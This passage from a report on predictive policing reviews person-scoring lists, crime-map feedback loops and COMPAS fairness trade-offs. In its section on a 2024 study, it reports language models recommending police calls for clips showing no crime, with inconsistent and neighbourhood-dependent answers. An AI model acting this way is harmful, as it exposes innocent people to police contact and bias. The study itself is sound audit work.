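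### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List ranked people instead of places. In a 2013 pilot, the police and the Illinois Institute of Technology used records of who had been arrested with whom to pick 426 people at the highest risk of gun violence. They were not necessarily on probation or known to be active criminals. District commanders received the names and decided for themselves how to respond.

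*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The pilot had no visible effect on the city's homicide trend. The software had picked out the people on the list as possible victims, but the researchers suggest that some officers may have used it to find suspects for shootings they were trying to solve, which would explain the arrests.

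A more innocent possible explanation for the extra arrests is that people on the list were more involved in shootings than the comparison group, in ways their records did not show. The arrests would then suggest that the software had picked the right people. Randomly choosing which high-risk people to list would have ruled this out, but matching people on their records can't.

According to a commentary archived by the AI Incident Database, three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014 were on the list. The list missed more than 99 percent of the victims, and more than 99 percent of the people on it were not murdered that year. Yet three deaths among 426 people is more than 40 times the rate for the city as a whole. This ratio is rough because it is based on only three deaths, but it shows that a list can pick out people in unusual danger and still miss almost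 every murder. The police replied that they had since more than doubled the list's accuracy, though doubling it would have raised the total to six of the 405 victims.

Whether such low precision matters depends on what the police do with the names. Saunders and colleagues mention the argument that wrongly flagging someone usually does less harm than missing a killer. The argument is persuasive if everyone flagged is offered help finding work, but much less so if they are stopped and searched more often. Chicago let each district decide how to respond, so the pilot could not show which response, if any, would have worked.

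The list also grew from 426 people in the pilot to far more than caseworkers could visit. Filter, an American online magazine, reported that one version held 398,684 people, equal to about one in seven of the city's residents.

In January 2020, the Chicago Office of Inspector General reviewed the list and its successor in *The Chicago Police Department's Former Predictive Risk Models*. The police had ended the programme on 1 November 2019, after spending ten years on the two models and receiving $3.8 million in federal grants. The office criticised unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and a lack of controls. An officer who doesn't know what a score means, or how old it is, may treat a man's high risk of being shot as evidence that he is dangerous.

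### Points for being stopped in Los Angeles

Los Angeles used PredPol alongside LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), a programme that scored individuals. People got points for supposed gang membership, being on parole or probation, violent crimes and gun arrests, plus a point for each recent encounter that officers had recorded. Officers then sought out the people with the most points.

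The inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the police, reviewed both programmes in March 2019. Different parts of the city had used different criteria to put people on the list and keep them there. Of those labelled "chronic offenders", 44 percent had been arrested for a violent crime once or not at all. The inspector general could not tell whether either programme had reduced crime, partly because the records of officers' time in PredPol's boxes were unreliable. The police ended LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol a year later.

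Adding a point for each police encounter can mislead even when the total is correct. A man on a heavily patrolled street will meet more officers than a man with the same habits on a lightly patrolled one, and his higher score then gives officers a reason to stop him again. The criteria were also inconsistent, so the same score could put someone on the list in one division but not in another. An evaluator who treats these lists as one programme may find no effect even if one division's version works.

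### British police forces and a homicide project

Place-based forecasting has spread widely in Britain. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (February 2025) that 32 police forces had used place-based tools and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. The report provides evidence of how common the tools are and how people experience the policing that follows, but it does not estimate the tools' effect on crime.

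In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study originally called the Homicide Prediction Project. The study used records of between 100,000 and 500,000 people to see whether data could help identify those most likely to kill. Statewatch said the documents suggested the study used data about victims and other people without convictions. The ministry said the study was only for research and covered only people with at least one conviction.

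The rarity of homicide limits what such a tool could do, however good the data. England and Wales have fewer than 600 homicides a year. Suppose that 300 of the killers are among 500,000 people in the data, and that a model flags 5,000 people, including 100 of those killers. The rate of killers among those flagged would be 33 times the group's average, which would be impressive, but 98 percent of the people flagged would not kill anyone that year. A probation service might reasonably use such a model to decide who gets more support, but it would be a poor reason to detain anyone.

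The government is still investing in place-based forecasts. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which is meant to help police anticipate where crime will happen. It wants the map in operation by 2030. If forces received the map in random order, researchers could compare those that had it with those still waiting.

### Testing cameras better

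Camera projects could cheaply avoid several of these failures, first by recording what staff do. Of the 38 jurisdictions in The Markup's investigation, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data to test the forecasts. Philadelphia's police cars had no location tracking, so researchers rode along on 101 shifts to see where officers went. A control room can automatically log the time and score of each alert, how long the operator watched and whether anyone sent a patrol. Officers would still have to record what they found and whom they stopped or searched.

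The Kent test is also worth copying. A camera system could hide its alerts on some randomly chosen shifts, while staff responded to what they noticed themselves. Reviewers could later compare the hidden alerts with what happened. If a man flagged as about to attack someone then walked away, they would know that no patrol sent in response to the alert had deterred him. It would be wrong to hide an alert about a stabbing in progress, so this method suits forecasts and reports of loitering better than the detection of violence.

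Testing whether the alerts prevent harm would take a long time. Suppose 20 people a month are seriously hurt on a square, and showing staff the alerts would prevent a fifth of these injuries. If the city switched the alerts on for a randomly chosen half of all days, the trial would need about three years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Including several similar squares could shorten it. Response times would give an answer sooner, because every incident provides a measurement, but a faster arrival helps only if it changes what happens next. The trial should also compare the alerts with a cheaper alternative. In Los Angeles the algorithm was compared with an analyst, and a camera system could be compared with an extra officer on the square at the hours when most assaults happen.

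The hit rates of the older tools don't apply to camera software. Plainfield's half a percent depended on the size of the boxes, the length of the shifts and a fixed quota of predictions, whereas camera software doesn't have to issue an alert when nothing reaches its threshold. Most alerts also don't cause the problems of a list, as long as staff check them at once and then delete them. But the Berlin tender for guarding government buildings specifies the detection of "repeated appearances", which requires the software to keep some record of a person between visits. The operator would then need rules for who is recorded, for how long and who corrects mistakes, which are the rules that failed in Los Angeles.

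## Do forecasts create the data that confirm them?

Los Angeles police scored people partly on their recent encounters with officers, so each stop could raise the score that led to the next one. In a feedback loop like this, a system's outputs shape the data later used to train or judge it. A crime map can create one too if officers find offences mainly where it sends them.

### Two districts with the same crime

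Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 60 offences in North and 40 in South, only because they patrolled North more. The department has 100 patrols a month, each patrol discovers one offence wherever it goes, and nobody else reports any. The department can either split its patrols in proportion to the recorded offences or send them all to the district with more recorded offences.

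| | Patrols split by record: North / South | North's share | All patrols to the top district: North / South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 40 | 60% | 60 / 40 | 60% |
| After month 1 | 120 / 80 | 60% | 160 / 40 | 80% |
| After month 2 | 180 / 120 | 60% | 260 / 40 | 87% |
| After month 3 | 240 / 160 | 60% | 360 / 40 | 90% |

If the department splits its patrols between the districts, the old imbalance never shrinks, even after officers have discovered 300 more offences. A commander who checked the forecast against the new records would find it perfectly accurate, because officers find 60 percent of new offences in North every month. If the department sends all its patrols to the top district, the imbalance grows. PredPol's map is closer to this second case, since it marks a fixed number of top-ranked squares and leaves out the rest.

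### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol's published algorithm to look for drug offences. They chose drugs because a national health survey measures drug use without relying on the police. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by combining the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

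Estimated drug use was about the same across the city, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011, it kept selecting areas that were already over-represented in those records. If police had followed its forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

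This first result involves no loop, because the algorithm only inherited the pattern of past policing. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra offences into later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted an increasingly large share of crime in the targeted squares. But the 20 percent was an assumption, and it limits the effect, because recorded crime in a square that the algorithm picked every day would end up 20 percent too high and stay there. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a loop can exist than of how strong it would be.

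In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum responded to the objection that people don't always take drugs at home, so a map of where users live may not show where offences happen. Lum replied that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. This only partly answers the objection, because police can more easily catch someone smoking on a corner than in a living room. But the loop doesn't depend on the survey. Even if the records were accurate at first, the extra offences police found in the targeted squares would make them less accurate.

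Another objection was that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company left it out because officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. That is a fair defence of the product, but it also means accepting Lum and Isaac's main point about forecasts that rely on offences officers choose to look for.

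### What the loop converges to

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically where such a loop ends. They used an urn containing red balls for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The chance that the next new ball is red is therefore:

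(red balls × crime rate in A) / (red balls × crime rate in A + black balls × crime rate in B)

If the two crime rates are equal, they cancel out, and the chance is the share of balls that are already red. That share eventually settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose average is the starting share. With 6 red and 4 black balls, A ends up with 60 percent of the patrols on average, but about a quarter of the time it ends up with less than half. A few lucky discoveries in the first weeks can permanently decide the outcome. With 60 red and 40 black balls, luck matters less, and A's final share will usually be between 50 and 70 percent. In both cases, the department never learns that the two areas have equal crime rates.

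In the model, if the crime rates in two areas differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. For example, if an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B, B should get about 52 percent of patrols in proportion to crime, but its share approaches 100 percent.

However, this result applies only in the very long run. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour, officers would have to discover roughly a trillion crimes before B had 90 percent of the balls. The loop is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or the model discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug offences a day, and removed 1 percent of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols went to the first area, which should have had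 56.7 percent of them.

### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If an area gets 60 percent of the patrols, 60 percent of the discoveries there then go unrecorded.

In the first month of the North and South example, the police would keep 24 of the 60 crimes they discovered in North and 24 of the 40 in South, so the new records would correctly show equal crime. Alternatively, they could keep every discovery and divide each district's total by its share of the patrols, which gives 100 for both districts. When Ensign and colleagues used the first method to filter the data going into PredPol's algorithm, its forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct split.

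Neither version works if South gets no patrols, because police then discover nothing there to keep or weight. The department has to send some officers to places the map doesn't recommend. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) found the same in simulations with 105 combinations of settings. On average, its measure of unfair patrol allocation rose from 0.7 to 21.5 percent. The rate at which police discovered crime outside the predicted hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in long-term fairness, far more than any other setting. Among the best settings, though, police discovered fewer incidents in total under the fairer ones, so a department may have to give up some arrests to find out whether its map is right.

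### Crimes that residents report

In the examples so far, police learn of crimes only by finding them. But according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6 percent. The makers of PredPol and HunchLab have used this in their defence, since a resident whose flat has been burgled can call the police wherever the patrols are.

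Such calls weaken the loop a great deal. Suppose residents of North and South each report 50 offences a month, on top of what patrols find. If the department splits its patrols in proportion to recorded offences, North's share of the records falls from 60 to 57 percent after one month and 55 percent after three, and keeps moving towards half. If all patrols go to the district with the most recorded offences, the reports don't stop North's share from rising to 73 percent after three months and levelling off at 75.

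Including crimes reported by residents also reduces the feedback in the urn model. If reports carry the same weight as crimes discovered by patrols, then under Ensign and colleagues' formula the area with the 11 percent crime rate would get 53.6 percent of patrols in the long run, instead of all of them. The correct share, in proportion to crime, is 52.4 percent. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes.

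In a simulation based on Bogotá, forecasts did not create the data that confirmed them. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey of about 10,000 residents, which found that between 13 and 33 percent of victims, depending on the district, had gone to the police. They simulated six years of crime, applied these reporting rates, and trained a model like PredPol's on the reported crimes alone. Each day the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares of the city that it predicted would be most dangerous.

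Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting, and the model gave it only 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported, got 126.1 percent of its true number of hot spots. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors, so they came from the data rather than PredPol's formula.

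Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots in each district roughly right, but the model still often put them in the wrong squares. To fix that, the city would need to survey hundreds of small areas separately. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which compares an area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An unusual profile gives auditors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that crimes are missing from the data.

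The Bogotá simulation never sent officers anywhere, so feedback did not cause the unfairness in its forecasts. Residents' reports may also be subject to some feedback. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research that people are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate. If heavy patrols and repeated searches destroy that trust, residents may call less often, and the map will show less crime even though the area is no safer.

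### Evidence from real patrols

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used the Los Angeles trial to check whether forecasts change who gets arrested. They compared days when officers carried the algorithm's map with days when officers carried an analyst's. They found no significant difference in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across the three divisions or inside the boxes marked on the maps. When officers used the algorithm, total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

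Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same for both kinds of map in two divisions, and lower for the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5 percent against 14.9 percent.

This is useful evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did. It doesn't show that either was fair, because the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records. The study also left out stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime, so a drug arrest in a box could not affect the next forecast, and the study therefore didn't test the loop that Lum and Isaac described. Two of the three researchers were founders and directors of PredPol.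 The researchers acknowledged that there might be reason to be pessimistic about software that used arrests or discretionary offences instead.

In a later study, *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found that the loop can run in either direction. The study covered a large US city that changed the list of crimes behind its PredPol map in November 2019. The software kept producing the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer received them, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes they never saw.

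Serious property and violent crime was nearly 30 percent lower in the boxes that officers received. For these crimes, patrols reduce new records, so the software is less likely to pick the same box again. The record can then mislead in the opposite way, because the box may be quiet only while officers keep visiting it. Traffic incidents, which officers mostly discover themselves, seemed to increase, though the evidence was weak. A forecast trained on traffic incidents would send officers back to the same boxes, where they would record more of them.

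Jabri also found a racial difference that the Los Angeles study had not. In the boxes and the blocks around them, arrests of white people for serious violence fell, but arrests of Black people did not. The city had no location data for its patrol cars, so Jabri inferred where they were from the boxes officers were told to visit.

### A simulation of Baltimore

If PredPol's forecasts create the data that confirm them, older methods might too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with two ordinary hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crime and one on at least a year. The study simulated 300 days of patrols, starting from real crime records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and only crimes that officers detected or residents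 reported went into the next day's forecast. The eight scenarios differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes.

PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police numbers relative to crime. But its patrols became more unequally distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios, and on most measures its bias grew faster than that of the hot-spot maps. By the last day, the longer-term hot-spot map was detecting the most crime in six scenarios. A city might therefore choose a different method after a month of testing than after several years.

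Patrols mostly moved towards White neighbourhoods when the simulation used all types of crime, but they moved towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so a drift towards White neighbourhoods could narrow the gap at first and later reverse it.

These results compare the methods with each other and provide little evidence about whether policing in Baltimore is fair. The simulation assumed that crime records were complete and accurate. If the police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, a map that matched the records would still have counted as fair. The simulation also assumed that residents reported crime equally often everywhere and that patrols didn't deter crime, contrary to what Akpinar and colleagues and Jabri found.

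### Where a loop could enter a camera system

Nobody has publicly documented a complete feedback loop in a behaviour-forecasting camera system, but some of the steps exist, and the rest can be inferred from how crime maps work. An alert resembles a crime discovered by a patrol because it can only come from a place with a camera and from behaviour that the software flags.

A feedback loop could start with the choice of camera sites, which in Berlin already depends partly on police records. Suppose two squares each have 100 fights a month, and residents report 40 in each. If cameras on one square reveal another 30, the records will show 70 fights there and 40 on the other, and the first square will seem to need more cameras. It is only an inference that Berlin would use the extra records this way. The city could avoid the problem by recording how the police learned of each fight and comparing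 squares only by the fights that people reported.

Operators could create a second loop by checking only what the software flags. This step is documented in France, where users rarely reviewed samples of video that had produced no alert. Suppose a square has 100 fights by day and 100 at night, and the software detects 80 of the daytime fights but only 40 of the night ones. The confirmed alerts would make the square look twice as violent by day. If the police then moved night patrols to the daytime, fewer officers would notice the fights that the software missed at night.

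Retraining could make the software worse. A developer who used the confirmed alerts would add 80 daytime fights and 40 night fights to the training data. If the developer also treated all the remaining video as normal, the data would include 20 daytime fights and 60 night fights labelled as harmless. The software could then learn to ignore fights like those it missed, whereas a crime that a patrol misses is just absent from the crime map. Berlin may train its software on recordings of passers-by, but it isn't publicly known whether developers there use confirmed alerts as labels. Training on staged fights, as in Mannheim, avoids this loop because the developers choose what to film.

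Reviewers could use a method similar to the discount that Ensign and colleagues proposed. They could check every alert and a random 1 percent of the unflagged video, then count each fight in the random sample as 100. The estimate would be noisy, but it would include fights that the software was bad at detecting.

This problem is more serious for alerts about suspicious behaviour than for alerts about punches, which victims or witnesses may report independently. If a loitering man plans a robbery and then abandons it, nobody calls the police to report it. To check the alert, officers have to stop him, and they may find something unrelated. Suppose they search 100 people flagged for loitering and find drugs on 10. If searching 100 random people on the same square would also turn up 10, the alerts don't help officers choose whom to search, yet the system's records show ten successes. The US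 airport programme had the same problem when it counted arrests for immigration offences and old warrants.

A stop can create the offence that seems to justify it. A man stopped after an alert while waiting for a friend may refuse to show his papers, argue and push an officer's hand away. If the police charge him with resisting and the evaluators count any offence after an alert as a success, the software gets credit for an offence that would not have happened without it. This remains an inference, because no public evidence shows how often it happens after camera alerts. Evaluators could avoid this error by counting only offences that began before the officers arrived and that match the software's prediction.

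### What freezing the software prevents

Because the French software did not learn while in use, an operator who wrongly confirmed an alert in June could not change what the same version flagged in July. The state also controlled what went into the software beforehand. The Sénat notes that the interior ministry supervised the whole design phase. The law's requirements included representative training data and a test phase under conditions similar to real use (Lelieur and Yamina, 2024).

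Users could still change the settings, as Cannes did when it raised its alert threshold. Officers notice false alerts but not missed events, so their feedback tends to push the threshold up. As it rises, the software can miss more events while its users become more satisfied.

A feedback loop could also arise when developers train the next version of the software. Legislators adopted Vuilletet's *Amendement no CL506* to the bill, which allowed developers to train the software for a limited time on a sample of real images from security cameras and drones. The sample had to be representative, and the state was responsible for selecting it. A random sample of all the video will include events that the current software misses, but if officials draw the sample from saved alerts, the new version will probably miss the same kinds of events.

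Freezing the software doesn't affect what officers do after an alert. Their arrests still enter the crime records, which may influence where the next cameras go. A frozen model also keeps the errors it was delivered with. Without an update, the French software would keep classifying some homeless people as objects, even if operators repeatedly rejected the alerts.

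## Who bears the errors?

The people the French software mistook for objects were often homeless, and an average error rate would not have revealed this. Researchers have argued longest about how to measure such differences in COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending.

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the COMPAS risk scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, because COMPAS labels only scores of 1 to 4 as low risk. The table covers the Black and white defendants whom the county scored before trial.

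| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

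Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher score meant about the same thing for both groups, because the tool's precision was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones.

Both sides calculated correctly but divided by different totals. Northpointe calculated the share of people with higher scores who had a new arrest, which is what a judge looking at a score wants to know. ProPublica calculated the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score, which matters more to a defendant who is going to stay out of trouble. ProPublica made this point in its rejoinder, noting that the tool had put 59 percent of all Black defendants in the higher-risk category, compared with 35 percent of white defendants.

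### Why a tool cannot satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two measures were bound to conflict. The argument uses four quantities for each group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of defendants with a new arrest.
- PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision.
- FNR (false negative rate) is the miss rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.
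- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, p × N have a new arrest, and the tool flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision and miss rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ. Suppose a tool has a precision of 60 percent and a miss rate of 40 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

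| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A developer could try to lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent as well. If precision stayed at 60 percent, the tool would catch only 26 percent of the people in that group who later had a new arrest, instead of 60 percent. If the miss rate stayed at 40 percent, precision in that group would have to rise to 78 percent, so flagged people there would have a 78 percent chance of a new arrest, compared with 60 percent for flagged people in the other group.

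In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest. If the tool's precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off for a "higher" score was too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained with a stricter one.

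These base rates are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the dataset that had raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it inflated the tool's overall precision, which falls from 61 to about 52 percent if the base rate is corrected and the error rates stay the same.

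The harm from a gap in false positive rates depends on what follows a high score. Suppose judges detained everyone with a high score for 30 extra days. Chouldechova's formula implies that, among defendants who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would spend about six more days in jail on average than white defendants. If a high score instead led to an offer of drug treatment, the same gap would mean that Black defendants were more often offered treatment they didn't need.

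### Calibration has the same problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions. The score should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 are arrested again. People who are arrested again should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are not. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate of new arrests.

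It is easy to see why in an example. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people with a new arrest, and y the average score of people without one. If both averages are the same in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and a group with a base rate of 30 percent, then:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.3x + 0.7y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the tool never makes a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a tool can nearly meet all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Removing race from the inputs doesn't avoid the problem, because the scoring rule in their model already has no access to a person's group. Replacing the software with a judge doesn't avoid it either.

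COMPAS also had a gap between women and men that was avoidable despite the theorem. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5 percent were arrested again within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these figures count new arrests, because nobody has a record of the crimes that defendants got away with. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. A tool that perfectly estimated the chance of rearrest would rate the first group 50 percent riskier, although both groups reoffend equally often. It would still pass a calibration test, because the test checks its estimates against the same arrests.

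A tool trained on arrests could overstate Black defendants' risk of drug offences and understate their risk of assault. In Oakland, drug arrests were concentrated in largely non-white areas, although estimated drug use was about the same across the city. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), which examined violent crime, found that people who committed assault or robbery were generally more likely to be arrested if they were white. One explanation discussed in the paper is that police put less effort into solving less serious violence against Black victims.

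Video seems to avoid this problem when the software forecasts an act such as a punch, which a camera can record whether or not anyone is arrested for it. It loses that advantage if the software has to flag people who look suspicious, because there may be no later event to check the flags against.

### Would a language model call the police?

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) tested how language models judge whether to call the police. Calacci told MIT News of a "real, imminent, practical threat" that someone would connect off-the-shelf models to home cameras and have them call the police automatically.

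The researchers used 928 clips that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had posted on the company's Neighbors app in 2019. The clips came from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, and each showed one person. Paid annotators labelled 39 percent of the clips as showing a theft or a break-in, and the rest as showing someone waiting at a door, leaving it or talking to a resident.

The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each clip. In separate prompts, they asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times per clip.

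| Share of answers | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Call the police, when the clip showed no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The figures for GPT-4 leave out its refusals, which made up 81 percent of its replies to the question about the police. In one clip, a visitor stood at a front door looking through papers. GPT-4's answer to the first question was that no crime was happening, but its answer to the question about the police was to call them, because the visitor might be stealing mail.

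Jain and colleagues call it norm inconsistency when a model applies different norms in similar situations. Saying "no crime" and "call the police" isn't always a contradiction, since a homeowner may sensibly report someone who is trying door handles. But if such caution explained the answers, the model would recommend the police much more often for clips that showed crimes. The paper's totals imply that Gemini recommended the police for about 58 percent of the crime clips and 38.5 percent of the others. For Claude the figures were about 47 and 43 percent. Only 41 percent of the clips for which Claude recommended the police showed a crime, barely more than random selection would have given.

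The models also gave different answers from one another. Claude differed from Gemini on whether to call the police for 65 percent of the clips, and from GPT-4 for 77 percent. Each model was fairly consistent when the researchers repeated a question, so the disagreement wasn't just random variation. Gemini was about as likely to recommend calling the police on someone who left the door straight away as on a thief. Claude was less likely to recommend it for someone breaking into a car than for someone waiting at a door. All three recommended it far more often at night.

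The person's skin tone made little difference. The neighbourhood seemed to matter more, although the prompts didn't mention it. After adjustment for what the person was doing, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents. For GPT-4, the estimated difference between a neighbourhood with no white residents and an entirely white one was 31 percentage points.

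The evidence for this effect is mixed. When the clips showed no crime, all three models recommended calling the police about equally often in majority-white and other neighbourhoods. When the clips did show a crime, Gemini recommended it more often in majority-white neighbourhoods (65 percent of the time) than in others (52 percent). GPT-4's estimate rests on only 257 clips, because it refused to answer about the rest. The models may have reacted to how the houses and streets looked, or people in different neighbourhoods may post different kinds of clips.

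### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on their successors. The closest test is *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026), which showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked, among other things, whether the person posed a security threat or looked suspicious. A face can't show such things, so "cannot tell" was the correct answer to eight of the nine multiple-choice questions about crime and policing.

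GPT-5.2 answered these nine questions correctly 86 percent of the time, and Llama-3.2-Vision only 7 percent. Qwen2.5-VL scored 83 percent, but its successor, Qwen3-VL, scored 46 percent. A wrong answer wasn't necessarily an accusation, because "no, this person is not a threat" also counted as wrong.

On average, the rate of unfavourable answers to these questions differed by only about two percentage points between racial groups. But when unfavourable answers are rare, a small gap can mean a large ratio. On the health questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers for 0.9 percent of Black faces and 0.1 percent of Asian faces, a ratio of nine to one. This ratio is weak evidence, though, because it compares about 19 answers with one. The same applies to cameras. If the false positive rate is 0.1 percent for one group and 0.2 percent for another, people in the second group face twice as many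 mistaken checks.

Other tests give conflicting results. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls, with and without a description of the suspect as a Black man. In three of five scenarios, including a stabbing and a street fight, the description had no measurable overall effect. It slightly raised the urgency the models assigned to a drunk man behaving aggressively outside a bar, though only in English, and lowered it in the remaining scenario.

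Sony AI built FHIBE, a set of more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people, to test models for bias. Everyone pictured had consented, according to Nature Asia's *Towards fairer human image datasets* (2025). Dataconomy reports that models asked about crimes these people might have committed gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin or of African or Asian ancestry. This result looks worse than the FairLens one, perhaps because asking about someone's possible crimes encourages an accusation.

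Bias can also enter through captions. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment by Fraser and Kiritchenko in which models captioned AI-generated crime scenes. Captions for Black men were more likely to mention violence or include invented weapons. In systems such as MoniTor, where a language model judges the caption, an invented weapon could lead directly to an alert.

### Errors at each step of the video software

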